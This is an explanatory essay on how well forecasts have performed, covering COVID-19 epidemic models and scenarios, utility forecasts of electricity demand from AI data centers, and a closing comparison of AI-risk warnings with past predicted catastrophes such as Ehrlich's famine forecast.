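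Their claim that infections peaked before the March 23 lockdown is plausible. In an article for the Spectator, Heneghan cites an average of 21 days between infection and death. Deaths in Britain peaked between about April 8 and 10, and counting back 21 days puts the peak of infections between March 18 and 20. This calculation is too simple because a few very long illnesses raise the average above the most common interval. If that interval was about 17 days, a sharp drop in infections on March 23 could also have produced a peak in deaths around April 9.

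More careful statistical work has still found problems with the Imperial estimate. The Imperial model allowed transmission to change only on selected dates, mostly those of government announcements, which makes it easy to attribute a change to an announcement. When other researchers rebuilt the model without that restriction, they concluded that R had probably fallen below 1 some days before lockdown. They did not conclude that lockdown had no effect. It may have made infections fall faster, or kept people at home who would otherwise have gradually returned to normal life.

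The objection weakens the claim about the legal order more than the claim that delay caused deaths. If the advice of March 16 was enough to stop infections from growing, then giving it on March 9 would have stopped them at a fifth of the level, assuming they were doubling every three days. That would have saved even more lives than the inquiry estimated. But people stayed at home partly because they had seen the news from Italy and knew that cases were rising in Britain, so they might not have responded as strongly a week earlier. Models fitted to what people did after March 16 cannot show how they would have responded before then.

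The estimate also covers only the first wave. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* points out that the inquiry does not claim the death toll for the whole pandemic would have been lower. Someone who avoided the virus in April could have caught it in the autumn. Many of those people would probably have lived long enough to receive a vaccine, which arrived in December 2020, but the number depends on what the government did in the meantime.

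Hallett made 19 recommendations, including open recruitment of experts to SAGE and regular reports to Parliament on the use of emergency powers. The UK government (2026) published its formal response on March 25. Neither open recruitment nor reports to Parliament would help much with the problem advisers faced in early March 2020, when they did not know how many people were infected and needed more testing to find out.

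### Sweden

Sweden did not order people to stay at home in spring 2020. It banned gatherings of more than 50 people, moved teaching for older students online and stopped visits to care homes. Shops, restaurants and schools for younger children stayed open. The government mostly relied on asking people to keep their distance and work from home if they could.

In April, researchers, several at Uppsala University, modeled Sweden's epidemic with an individual-based model similar to Imperial's. They projected that the country's existing policy would lead to about 96,000 deaths, with a range of 52,000 to 183,000, and that demand for intensive care would peak in May at more than 40 times normal capacity. About 5,500 Swedes had died of COVID-19 by the beginning of July, and roughly 10,000 by the end of the year. Hospitals came under severe strain but roughly doubled their intensive care beds and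 did not run out.

The Swedish projection is a better test than the projection of 510,000 deaths in Britain because it assumed the policy that Sweden actually followed, and it was badly wrong. The modelers had included the government's rules but greatly underestimated how much people would change their behavior voluntarily. Swedes traveled less, worked from home and stayed away from older relatives. With an R0 of 2.4, a 40 percent cut in contacts reduces R to 1.44 and lengthens the doubling time from about 5 days to about 12. If people become more careful as deaths rise and less careful as deaths fall, they can hold R near 1 for months. A model with fixed behavior cannot reproduce this pattern.

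The same omission affects any estimate of what a lockdown achieved. A modeler who assumes that people would otherwise have behaved normally attributes every contact they avoided to the law. The proper comparison is with an epidemic in which frightened people stay at home without an order, and nobody observed that in Britain after March 23.

Sweden's experience does not show that Britain could have done without a lockdown. By July 2020 Sweden had fewer deaths per person than Britain but about ten times as many as Norway or Finland, which had imposed stricter rules early. Britain also has more crowded cities and larger households, and its epidemic was further advanced by mid-March than anyone realized. Sweden's official commission, which reported in 2022, considered it broadly right to rely on voluntary measures. But it concluded, much as Hallett later did about Britain, that the government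 should have taken stronger action in February and March 2020.

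## COVID-19 forecasts and scenarios after the first lockdown

During the pandemic, modelers in the United States and Britain produced both forecasts and scenarios, and officials and journalists often mistook the scenarios for forecasts. A hospital manager planning next week's staffing needs a forecast, which anyone can check a week later. A minister deciding whether to close pubs needs scenarios of what would happen under each choice, and most of these can never be checked because the country follows only one course.

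### The White House model

On March 29, 2020, Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, praised a new model from Christopher Murray's team. *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as the Chris Murray model* (IHME, 2020) confirms that this was the model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. Two days later, the White House projected 100,000 to 240,000 American deaths even with strict measures. According to Euronews (2020), Birx said this range came from combining Imperial College's model with half a dozen others.

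IHME's first model did not simulate infections. It fitted a curve to the number of deaths so far, assuming that the total by day t would follow

D(t) = (p/2)[1 + erf(α(t − β))],

where p is the final death toll, β is the day when deaths peak, α sets how fast they rise, and erf is a standard S-shaped function. Daily deaths are then proportional to

exp(−α²(t − β)²),

which is a bell curve. Because the distance from the peak is squared, deaths are the same ten days after the peak as ten days before it. *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics Away from Peaks* gives an example. If the peak is two weeks away, the model returns the epidemic to today's level in four weeks, and it keeps shrinking rapidly after that.

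Epidemics do not necessarily decline as fast as they grow. At the R of 2.4 that Imperial assumed in March 2020, infections double every five days. If a lockdown then lowers R to 0.8, they halve only every 20 days. For infections to fall as fast as they rose, R would have to drop to about 0.42, which would mean cutting contacts by 83 percent. IHME's team relied heavily on data from Wuhan, where a very strict lockdown had already ended the first wave.

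In late March the IHME team projected about 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. It also projected fewer than 10 deaths a day by early June, when more than 700 Americans a day were still dying. *Caution Warranted* (2020), an editorial in a medical journal, had called the model's appearance of certainty "seductive". Its main objection, quoted in Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*, was that the model had "no epidemiologic basis".

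The philosopher Andrew Schroeder defended the model in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021). In early April the model projected about 60,000 deaths, but 107,000 Americans had died by the end of May. Schroeder points out that the projection assumed every state would close schools and nonessential businesses and order people to stay at home until May 30, which many never did. He concludes that the model showed a best case, and that the White House misused it by citing it to support much shorter and looser restrictions.

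He is right about the assumption, which appeared in the heading of IHME's web page. But Murray himself said "we were willing to make a forecast", and the assumption doesn't justify the symmetrical curve. Deaths fell much more slowly than they had risen, even in places with strict lockdowns, such as Italy and New York. A review by the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium noted that the method couldn't capture slow declines or resurgences. In May, IHME replaced it with a model that did simulate transmission.

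### Scoring the short-term forecasts

In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from outside teams every week and combined them into a single forecast. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports 110 models from more than 90 teams by May 2022.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored death forecasts made between April 2020 and October 2021. The number of models available grew from four at the start to about 41 a week in 2021, and 28 of them had submitted enough forecasts to be compared. The comparison included a simple baseline, which predicted that weekly deaths over the next month would equal last week's.

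Each team gave a central estimate and ranges, so the score had to reward ranges that were narrow and contained the outcome as often as claimed. For a 95 percent range, the penalty is its width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Suppose 1,250 people die. A forecast of 800 to 1,200 has a penalty of 2,400, which is 400 for its width plus 2,000 for missing by 50 deaths. A wider forecast of 600 to 1,400 has a penalty of 800. The evaluators combined the penalties for several ranges and divided the result by the baseline's result.

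| Forecast of deaths | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model (UMass-MechBayes) | 0.63 | 93% |
| IHME's later model | 0.79 | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The combined forecast had 39 percent less error than a baseline that assumed nothing would change, and it beat that baseline in every state. The best single model did nearly as well, but nobody could have known in advance which model that would be. Nine of the models did no better than the baseline.

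Accuracy fell quickly as forecasts extended further ahead. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76 percent more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was three to four times as large as at one week. *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (Bhatia, Parag and colleagues, 2023) reports good results for Imperial's own short-term forecasts in 81 countries. The ranges meant to contain 50 percent of outcomes contained 56 percent at one week and 46 percent at four.

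The models did worse than these averages when accuracy mattered most. They generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling, because they projected the recent trend forward.

Forecasts of cases failed more seriously than forecasts of deaths. People test positive weeks before they die, so modelers can use recent cases to forecast deaths, but they have no equally good early signal for cases. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline at state level. Forecasts would have been most useful to hospitals during surges, but fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95 percent ranges as cases climbed in the winter of 2020 and again with the Delta and Omicron variants. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

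### Scenarios and the policies they assume

Modelers forecasting more than a few weeks ahead also have to guess what governments will do. In the summer of 2020, a team based mainly in Melbourne projected infections in 72 cities and regions to help choose sites for trials of the Janssen vaccine. They ran five scenarios for each place, mostly with restrictions staying the same or easing slightly, and took the highest and lowest results as bounds for September 15 to October 31. Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues later found that reported cases fell within the bounds in only 27 of the 72 places (*Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, 2023).

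The team tested 17 possible explanations, including poverty, age and testing rates. Only correct assumptions about future policy significantly predicted success after adjusting for other factors. The projections succeeded in 25 of the 51 places where the team had guessed policy correctly, and in 2 of the 21 where it had guessed wrong.

Knowing the policy therefore made the projections much more accurate, but they were still wrong about half the time. The bounds were narrow because they covered only the central results of the five scenarios. For Paris, the team projected that 0.41 to 0.52 percent of residents would test positive in a month, but 3.7 percent did. New York counted as a success partly because its bounds were wider, from almost zero to 0.64 percent.

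A bad projection may also lead to an unexpected policy, because governments often tighten restrictions when cases rise unexpectedly. The errors fit this explanation. Surprise restrictions should have left the projections too high, but 78 percent of the misses were too low.

American modelers tried to separate errors in their assumptions from errors in their models by stating the assumptions more systematically. The Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020, usually chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a variant spread, and combined a high and a low value for each into four scenarios, which several teams modeled independently. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, found that unforeseen variants made the assumptions obsolete after 22 weeks on average. Even when they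 scored only the weeks and scenarios closest to reality, the teams' combined 95 percent ranges contained just under 80 percent of outcomes, compared with about 40 percent for a typical individual model.

### The 4,000-a-day chart

On October 31, 2020, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced a second lockdown for England. At the same press conference, his chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, showed a chart of winter scenarios from four modeling groups, all assuming no new restrictions. Deaths passed 4,000 a day in December in the highest scenario, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, and peaked at around 2,000 a day in the others.

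The highest curve was about three weeks old, and the Cambridge group had already produced lower estimates. It showed around 1,000 deaths a day by the beginning of November, when the real number was under 300. Scaling the whole curve down to match the real starting point would give a peak of very roughly 1,100 deaths a day, still slightly above the worst days of April 2020.

A corrected chart would therefore have supported the same decision, which the government had made before the public saw any chart. On September 21, its scientific advisers had recommended a short lockdown. They also had more reliable evidence than the winter scenarios. SPI-M-O, the modeling group that advised SAGE, projected current growth a few weeks ahead. According to *Chapter 5* of the December 2022 technical report by Britain's chief medical officers and other officials, these projections indicated that daily hospital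 admissions in England could match or exceed the spring peak if nothing changed.

The lockdown changed the conditions, so the outcome can't show whether the scenarios were accurate. Deaths in Britain averaged roughly 400 to 500 a day for the next several weeks, then peaked at about 1,300 in January 2021, after restrictions had eased and the more contagious Alpha variant had spread. But critics could compare the chart with the deaths already reported, and they did so within days. The statistics regulator rebuked the government for not publishing the data and assumptions behind the chart. *Chapter 5* explains that the groups had prepared the scenarios for winter planning, and complains that many news outlets reported only the most pessimistic one. The complaint about the press is fair, but the government had chosen to show that scenario on television.

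### Reopening in steps

By February 2021 England was in a third lockdown and vaccination was under way. The government had to decide how fast to reopen without knowing how well the vaccines would prevent infection or how quickly people would resume normal life. SPI-M-O's scenarios showed that both would strongly affect the outcome, and that vaccination alone would almost certainly not stop the virus from spreading. A further wave was therefore likely whenever restrictions ended, and its size would depend on how many older people had been vaccinated by then.

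The University of Warwick's modelers assumed that two vaccine doses would prevent 88 percent of hospital admissions in their central case and 70 percent in a cautious one. The cautious assumption implied two and a half times as many admissions among vaccinated people exposed to the virus, because 30 percent of admissions would still occur rather than 12 percent.

The modelers recommended that ministers reopen in response to data rather than on fixed dates, and did not choose between the assumptions. The government planned four steps at least five weeks apart. Four weeks allowed the effect of each step to show up in the data, and the fifth gave businesses notice. Before each step, SPI-M-O showed what would follow if it raised R by different amounts, and officials could then see which scenario the country was following.

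This was close to the staged plan described at the start, though the triggers were loose and had no numerical thresholds. Ministers had to judge whether vaccination was going well, whether it was reducing serious illness, whether hospitals were at risk and whether new variants had changed the situation.

In June, with the Delta variant spreading, the checks led the government to postpone the last step from June 21 to July 19. Matt Keeling, who led the Warwick team, said in Plus Magazine's *Shining a light on COVID modelling* that the reason was uncertainty about the vaccines, and that the projections had not shown that reopening would definitely cause serious problems. By July 19, the share of adults with two doses had risen from under 60 percent to nearly 70 percent.

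The Warwick team later compared its projections with events. Hospital admissions mostly stayed within the projected ranges, but the team had overestimated deaths, probably because treatment improved. In February, the team had also assumed that people would use each new freedom immediately, but they became less cautious only gradually. For the last step of reopening, it tried seven assumptions about behavior, and a slow, steady return to normal fitted best. Other modelers made the same mistake for longer. The day before the final reopening, Neil Ferguson said that 100,000 cases a day was almost inevitable. Reported cases had just peaked at around half that and soon fell.

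Most of the evidence comes from modelers and officials judging their own work, but the 2021 reopening is still the best example of models improving a pandemic decision in Britain. The scenarios were more useful than a single forecast of July admissions would have been, even a more accurate one, because they showed ministers what they needed to find out. The five-week gaps between steps then gave ministers time to do so.

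### Omicron

The Omicron variant reached Britain in late November 2021, and infections were soon doubling every two or three days. On December 11, a team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine published scenarios in which England imposed nothing stricter than the mask rules, home working and vaccine passes it had just announced. In these scenarios, between 25,000 and 75,000 people died by the end of April. A week later, SPI-M-O reported scenarios in which deaths in England peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day.

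The cabinet met on December 20 and decided against further restrictions. The government relied instead on a faster booster campaign and people's own caution. About 100 Conservative members of Parliament had voted against vaccine passes the week before, so Johnson also had political reasons to hold back.

Hospital admissions in England peaked at a little over 2,000 a day, below the peak in even the London team's mildest scenario. Daily deaths stayed under 300. Total deaths over the five months were much closer to the projections, at somewhat over 20,000, partly because a second form of Omicron prolonged the epidemic.

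The London team's main error was assuming that Omicron was as dangerous as Delta. At the end of December, British health officials estimated that an Omicron case was about a third as likely as a Delta case to lead to a hospital admission. If deaths fell in the same proportion, the range of 25,000 to 75,000 deaths would become roughly 8,000 to 25,000. Doctors in South Africa had already reported milder illness, but *Chapter 5* argues that nobody could tell whether the same would be true in Britain, where the population is older and had different immunity.

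Ministers were right about the outcome but took a considerable risk. Waiting was useful because evidence on severity would arrive within days. It could also have been very harmful, because infections that double every two and a half days grow 16-fold in ten days, and a lockdown at that point would have come too late to prevent most of them.

### Who chooses the scenarios

On December 18 Fraser Nelson, the editor of the Spectator, asked Graham Medley, co-chair of SPI-M-O, why the scenarios did not include a milder Omicron. "We generally model what we are asked to model," Medley replied. He said that officials and modelers discussed what the officials needed, and that decision-makers were generally interested only in situations that required a decision.

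Leaving mild outcomes out of the scenarios makes some sense, because nobody needs a detailed plan for a wave that hospitals can easily handle. But under the cost-loss rule, a minister has to know how likely it is that no action will be needed, and a set of scenarios that omits that possibility makes harm look certain. Within weeks, some modelers did publish runs with a milder variant.

Medley also told a parliamentary committee that the worst outcome for him would be the government asking why nobody had warned it how bad things could get, so his group would always include a worst case more severe than what happened. That is a reasonable policy for an adviser who is blamed for missed disasters but not for unnecessary restrictions, but someone else then has to supply the rest of the range of possible outcomes. In January 2022, Bob Seely, a Conservative member of Parliament, called the models'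 influence "a national scandal". Keeling replied that his team's projections had been too low as often as too high, which was broadly true of its projections of hospital admissions in 2021.

*Chapter 5* acknowledges that officials supplied some of the assumptions, such as the speed of vaccination, and that early in the pandemic they asked for predictions no model could provide. It says the requests improved once a government co-chair and staff who understood both modeling and policy began shaping them.

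The American Scenario Hub had a simpler safeguard, which was to require both a low and a high value for each uncertain factor. The hub cancelled a round of projections because of Omicron, but it made severity one of the factors in the next two rounds, and later estimates of severity fell between the two values.

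## Electricity forecasts for AI data centers

American utilities are again planning power plants and transmission lines around forecasts of steep growth in demand. The utilities expect more than half of that growth to come from data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems and other online services. Data centers used about 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024, and the latest forecasts for 2030 range from 9 to 17 percent. Demand is rising, but many utility forecasts start from developers' requests for power, and developers request far more than they will use.

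### Half the grid for the internet

In May 1999 the consultant Mark Mills published a report on the internet's electricity use for the Greening Earth Society, a group with ties to the coal industry. He and Peter Huber summarized it in Forbes under the headline "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes their calculation that at least 100 million devices on the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 8 percent of US demand, and that other computers raised the total to 13 percent. Mills and Huber projected that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within a decade.

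Mills used the claim to argue against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In February 2000 he told a House subcommittee that limits on coal would conflict with the digital economy's need for power. His testimony probably had little effect on the treaty's prospects, because the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that exempted developing countries, as Kyoto did.

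Jonathan Koomey of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared Mills's assumptions with measurements. In *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’*, Koomey (2000) points out that Mills assumed that a personal computer and monitor drew 1,000 watts, when measurements showed 150 to 200. Correcting such errors cut the internet's estimated share of electricity use by a factor of eight, to about 1 percent. All office, telecommunications and network equipment, including the power used to manufacture it, accounted for about 3 percent.

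National statistics also contradicted the claim. If computers had grown from 13 percent of electricity use to half in ten years while all other use stayed flat, total use would have risen by 5.7 percent a year. The head of the government's energy statistics agency told the same hearing that electricity sales had grown by 2.1 percent a year since 1995, more slowly than in the previous decade. In *Wild claims about electricity used by computers that just won't die*, Koomey lists a Wall Street Journal article that Huber and Mills published seven months after the hearing, and complains that Mills later returned with some of the same claims.

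### From a request to a forecast

A developer who wants to open a data center in 2030 applies to the local utility for, say, 500 megawatts. The utility studies how the connection would affect its grid and may add some or all of the 500 megawatts to its demand forecast. Regional grid operators then use the utilities' forecasts to plan transmission lines and, in some places, to buy generating capacity.

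Some data center developers apply to several utilities and withdraw the applications that become slow or expensive, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., has found that developers often don't tell a utility about their other requests. One project can therefore inflate several forecasts (Levy 2025, *Some consumers are paying to power data centers that don’t exist yet*).

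Developers request more power than they will use because requests are cheap. Suppose a place in the queue costs $100,000 and power at the right site would be worth $50 million. By the cost-loss rule, a developer should buy the place if the chance of using it is more than 0.2 percent. Karl Rábago, a former Texas regulator, told Utility Dive that at such prices "you'll buy queue positions all day long". Astrid Atkinson, who runs a grid software company, told the same publication that requests outnumber the data centers that get built by five or ten to one.

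To turn requests into a forecast, a utility has to estimate how many projects developers will finish and how much power each will draw. The table shows the demand that would result from 10,000 megawatts of requests.

| Share of requested power that developers build | Sites draw half of what they requested | Sites draw three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 MW | 1,500 MW |
| 30% | 1,500 MW | 2,250 MW |
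| 50% | 2,500 MW | 3,750 MW |

Developers have requested 1,066 gigawatts of power across the United States, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to 28 percent of it, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). RMI's *Planners Have Tools to Manage Large Load Forecast Uncertainty. Are They Working?* reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, compared past requests with results and found that data centers reached only about half of their requested load and that large customers connected about 220 days late on average. ERCOT now halves the requests and delays them by 180 days in its forecast.

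Halving developers' requests for power is a sensible correction, but it could become a case of assumption drag, in which forecasters keep relying on an outdated assumption. ERCOT's evidence comes from customers due to connect between 2022 and 2024, before developers began planning the largest AI sites. Developers who know that a utility will halve their requests also have a reason to ask for twice as much.

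### AEP Ohio's queue

AEP Ohio's customers use 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts at peak. Data center developers had asked the utility for another 30,000 megawatts, and it had stopped accepting new data center connections. In July 2025 the state regulator approved special terms for data centers and told the utility to lift its moratorium (PUCO, 2025).

According to the law firm Vorys, developers in the queue had 45 days to request and pay for a study of their connection, estimated to cost $10,000 to $100,000, or lose their place. Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff* reports that those who then signed a contract had to pay for at least 85 percent of their subscribed power for up to 12 years, even if they used less. Sites under 25 megawatts and data centers already under contract were exempt.

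Developers paid for studies of only about 13,000 megawatts and eventually signed contracts for 5,642. The maximum study fee for a 500-megawatt site is 20 cents per kilowatt, too little to deter anyone with a serious plan. The fee alone doesn't explain the drop, because developers also knew about the 85 percent rule when they decided whether to pay. Some may also have moved their projects to other states, where the projects would still add to demand.

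The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which is challenging the terms in the state supreme court, says AEP never used the 30,000 figure as a forecast for planning. In the Marietta Times article *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the association's president adds that AEP has not reduced the forecast it gives PJM. But RMI finds that AEP Ohio's forecast of demand in 2030 fell by about a third after the new terms took effect.

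The parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), had earlier asked PJM to add 17,890 megawatts to the 2030 forecast for its territory. It argued that the size of the queue protected against some projects falling through. That holds if projects fail for separate reasons, such as a local zoning dispute, but not if many requests are duplicates or if a fall in demand for AI would stop most of the projects at once. By September 2025, the company was counting only projects in the central Ohio queue that had paid for a study.

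### Forecasts for 2030 and demand so far

Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) adds up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with federal regulators. In 2022 they expected summer peak demand to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. They raised that to 38 gigawatts in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. Each forecast is steeper than the last, whereas successive forecasts in the NERC fan became less steep. About 90 of the 166 gigawatts come from data centers. Grid Strategies thinks utilities may be overstating data center growth by about 25 gigawatts.

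Other researchers do not rely on connection requests. Berkeley Lab's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts from past and expected shipments of servers and AI chips, then estimates how much power the equipment draws and how much cooling it needs. In *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson and colleagues), the utilities' research institute, EPRI, looks at data centers that are running, under construction or planned, and makes different assumptions about how many developers will finish. EPRI's figures include cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley Lab leaves out.

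| Estimate of data center use | Terawatt-hours | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, Berkeley Lab | 192 | 4.7% |
| 2030, Berkeley Lab, reference case | 649 | 11.8% |
| 2030, Berkeley Lab, full range | 521 to 843 | 9.5 to 15.3% |
| 2030, EPRI | about 380 to 790 | 9 to 17% |

Both groups' forecasts have risen. EPRI's is about 60 percent higher than the one it made in 2024. But Berkeley Lab's estimate for 2024 was at the low end of its earlier range, partly because companies had shipped fewer AI chips than analysts first reported. That estimate comes from a model, since nobody meters all the country's data centers. The largest uncertainty Berkeley Lab tested for 2030 is how heavily the servers that answer users' requests will be used and how much power they will draw when idle. Higher values for both would add 20 percent.

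Koomey is more skeptical. His *New report out today* (2026) summarizes a guide for regulators that he wrote with the research group GridLab and published in March. The guide calls projections of data center demand highly uncertain and urges regulators to examine the assumptions behind them. In an August talk to the Ohio manufacturers, he said conventional forecasts were probably at the high end of the possible range. He receives funding from Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD for other work on data center electricity, and Nvidia paid for his 2025 report, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025) discloses.

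Koomey's slides *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2026) show that total US electricity use did not grow between 2018 and 2023, then rose by 2.1 percent in 2024 and 2.4 percent in 2025. Use has not grown in much of the country. Of four Ohio utilities, only AEP Ohio has seen significant growth in recent years.

Unlike in 1999, the national totals are consistent with the forecasts. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies that data center use grows by about 22 percent a year. At that rate, data centers would have added about 43 terawatt-hours in 2025, less than half of the national increase of roughly 98. But the percentages in the table rely on a forecast of total US demand that requires growth of about 5.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, more than twice the recent rate. Ritchie notes in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* that growth this fast was common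 in the 1950s and 1960s, though from a much smaller base.

### Prices, spending and old coal plants

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available, and it buys enough capacity to meet the peak demand it forecasts. The cost of this capacity rose from $2.2 billion for 2024–25 to $16.4 billion for 2027–28. In Power Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn’t Break the Power Grid*, Tom Bailey, an executive at a data center operator, attributes the increase mainly to data center forecasts. Companies can build few new plants before the capacity is needed, so a small increase in forecast demand can greatly raise the price paid to every plant. A lower forecast would have reduced customers' bills, and customers don't get their money back if the data centers never open.

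ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) objects that similar growth has not raised household bills in every region, and blames arrangements that pay generators based on forecasts. This criticism of the market's design is fair, but those arrangements also make a bad forecast more expensive in PJM's territory than in most places.

Utilities across the country raised their five-year spending plans by about 20 percent in a year. AEP, which operates in 11 states, raised its plan by 30 percent in October 2026 (Howland 2026, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*). The plan now totals $100 billion for 2027 to 2031, including $37 billion for transmission and $36 billion for power plants.

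AEP justifies this with contracts for 84 gigawatts of new demand by 2031, 92 percent of it for data centers and other computing. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies that all U.S. data centers together will need about 104 gigawatts of additional connection capacity between 2024 and 2030. One company is unlikely to serve so much of the country's growth, so either the national forecast is too low or AEP's customers have contracted for more than they will use.

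Some utilities also plan to keep coal plants open longer and build more gas plants. WRI, an environmental research group, warns that this could lock in decades of emissions even if the demand never arrives. Delaying a coal plant's retirement is easier to reverse than building a gas plant, because the owner can still close the old plant in two years but would need decades to recover the cost of a new one.

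### Making the applicant pay for the error

A deposit or fee removes the least serious requests but covers little of the loss if a project fails. ComEd, the Chicago utility, charges $1 million for requests of 50 megawatts or more. That is $20 per kilowatt for a 50-megawatt project but only $1 per kilowatt for a 1,000-megawatt campus, so the fee deters large requests least. A charge per megawatt would fix this by applying the same rate to projects of every size.

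Minimum payments protect other customers and improve the forecast by giving developers a strong reason not to request more power than they need. In AEP Ohio's territory, the minimum is 85 percent, so a data center that contracts for 500 megawatts and never draws more than 250 still pays for 425. Dominion Energy proposed a minimum of 60 percent in Virginia, under which the same data center would pay for 300.

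But the payments can end long before the equipment wears out. After five years, plus the time allowed for building up its load, an AEP Ohio data center can leave by paying 36 months of minimum charges. That commits it to at least eight years of payments toward lines that may last for forty. The payments also depend on the company honoring its contract, and WPPSS defaulted after its take-or-pay contracts failed.

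AEP Ohio's terms also don't reimburse a family in Philadelphia for a higher PJM capacity price. In August 2026, Ohio closed a smaller gap by requiring AEP Ohio to buy power separately for any data center that returns to the utility's default electricity supply, and to charge that data center the full cost (VW Independent, *PUCO issues customer protection order*, 2026).

The manufacturers argue that minimum payments increase AEP's revenue, and their expert witness testified that the terms could add several billion dollars to customers' costs. They have a point about incentives, because a utility that earns a return on what it builds has less reason to question a request once the applicant has guaranteed most of the payments.

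Building in stages limits the loss if demand falls short of the forecast. AEP's largest new customer is a planned 10.4-gigawatt data center campus at Piketon, Ohio, almost as large as AEP Ohio's entire peak demand. Existing lines can serve its first 800 megawatts. BIC Magazine's *AEP selects Jacobs and WSP to lead $37B transmission grid expansion* reports that AEP will then add three lines, in late 2028, 2029 and 2030, and that the customer will repay their cost over 20 years. The campus's use of the first line would be a useful trigger for building the third, if AEP could wait that long. But construction starts in early 2027, and work on the later lines may have to begin before anyone knows how much power the campus needs.

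Lead times are the main obstacle to investing in stages. A data center takes two or three years to build, while a large gas plant takes about four and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. Utilities therefore often have to commit money before data center developers do.

### If utilities build too little

In August 2020 a heat wave pushed demand in California above what planners had prepared for, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. Koomey himself lists outages as a greater danger than overbuilding. Vincent Sorgi, who runs the Pennsylvania utility PPL, told analysts in 2025 that the "near-term risk of overbuilding generation simply does not exist". PPL has an interest in growth, but he may be right about the near term, since a large gas plant ordered that year would not open until about 2029, which puts the risk of overbuilding mostly in the 2030s.

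A shortage need not cause blackouts. Utilities can make new data centers wait, as AEP Ohio did, which delays investment instead. The harm from that delay can still be large, and inflated queues make it worse. Bailey writes that power once allocated to Intel's planned chip factory near Columbus has gone to a Meta data center.

Delays also make the forecasts harder to check. A data center can't use grid electricity until its utility connects it, so if demand in 2030 falls short of the forecasts, the reason may be that utilities built too slowly. RMI cites a JP Morgan estimate from May 2026 that developers had not started building more than 60 percent of the capacity planned for 2027. Forecasters would need to know how many of those projects were waiting for power and how many had lost their customers.

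## What carries over to forecasts about AI

Utilities have to forecast how much electricity AI will use so they can plan power lines for data centers. Governments also want to know what AI systems will soon be able to do and whether they could cause a catastrophe, but they have much less evidence for those forecasts. People on both sides of the debate over AI's capabilities and risks cite past forecasts of famine, oil depletion and epidemics. Many of them compare how alarmed or confident the forecasters sounded, which is little help in judging whether AI forecasts will fail for the same reasons.

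### Ehrlich, peak oil and the early days of COVID-19

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, wrote in Time that building a superhumanly smart AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) likens him to Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted that "the end" would come within 15 years.

Ehrlich's famine forecast was unconditional. He predicted starvation "in spite of any crash programs", as quoted in Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026). The forecast failed mainly because farmers could grow much more food and had good reason to. Yudkowsky's claim is conditional on someone building a particular kind of machine, so years without one neither confirm nor refute it.

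The analogy would be stronger if AI had an equivalent of the new wheat, a remedy that people would adopt for their own benefit. One candidate is the work companies already do to control their AI products, because they want those products to do what customers ask. But a farmer who planted a bad variety could go back to the old seed the next year. If Yudkowsky is right, people could not recover from the first serious failure to control AI.

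*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, lists the population bomb, peak oil and other predicted catastrophes that never occurred. A list made up only of failures can't show how often such warnings fail. One of its examples is also doubtful. CSIS cites a 2019 warning of a pandemic that would quickly kill tens of millions of people, and replies that COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure includes only the deaths countries reported, and the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone.

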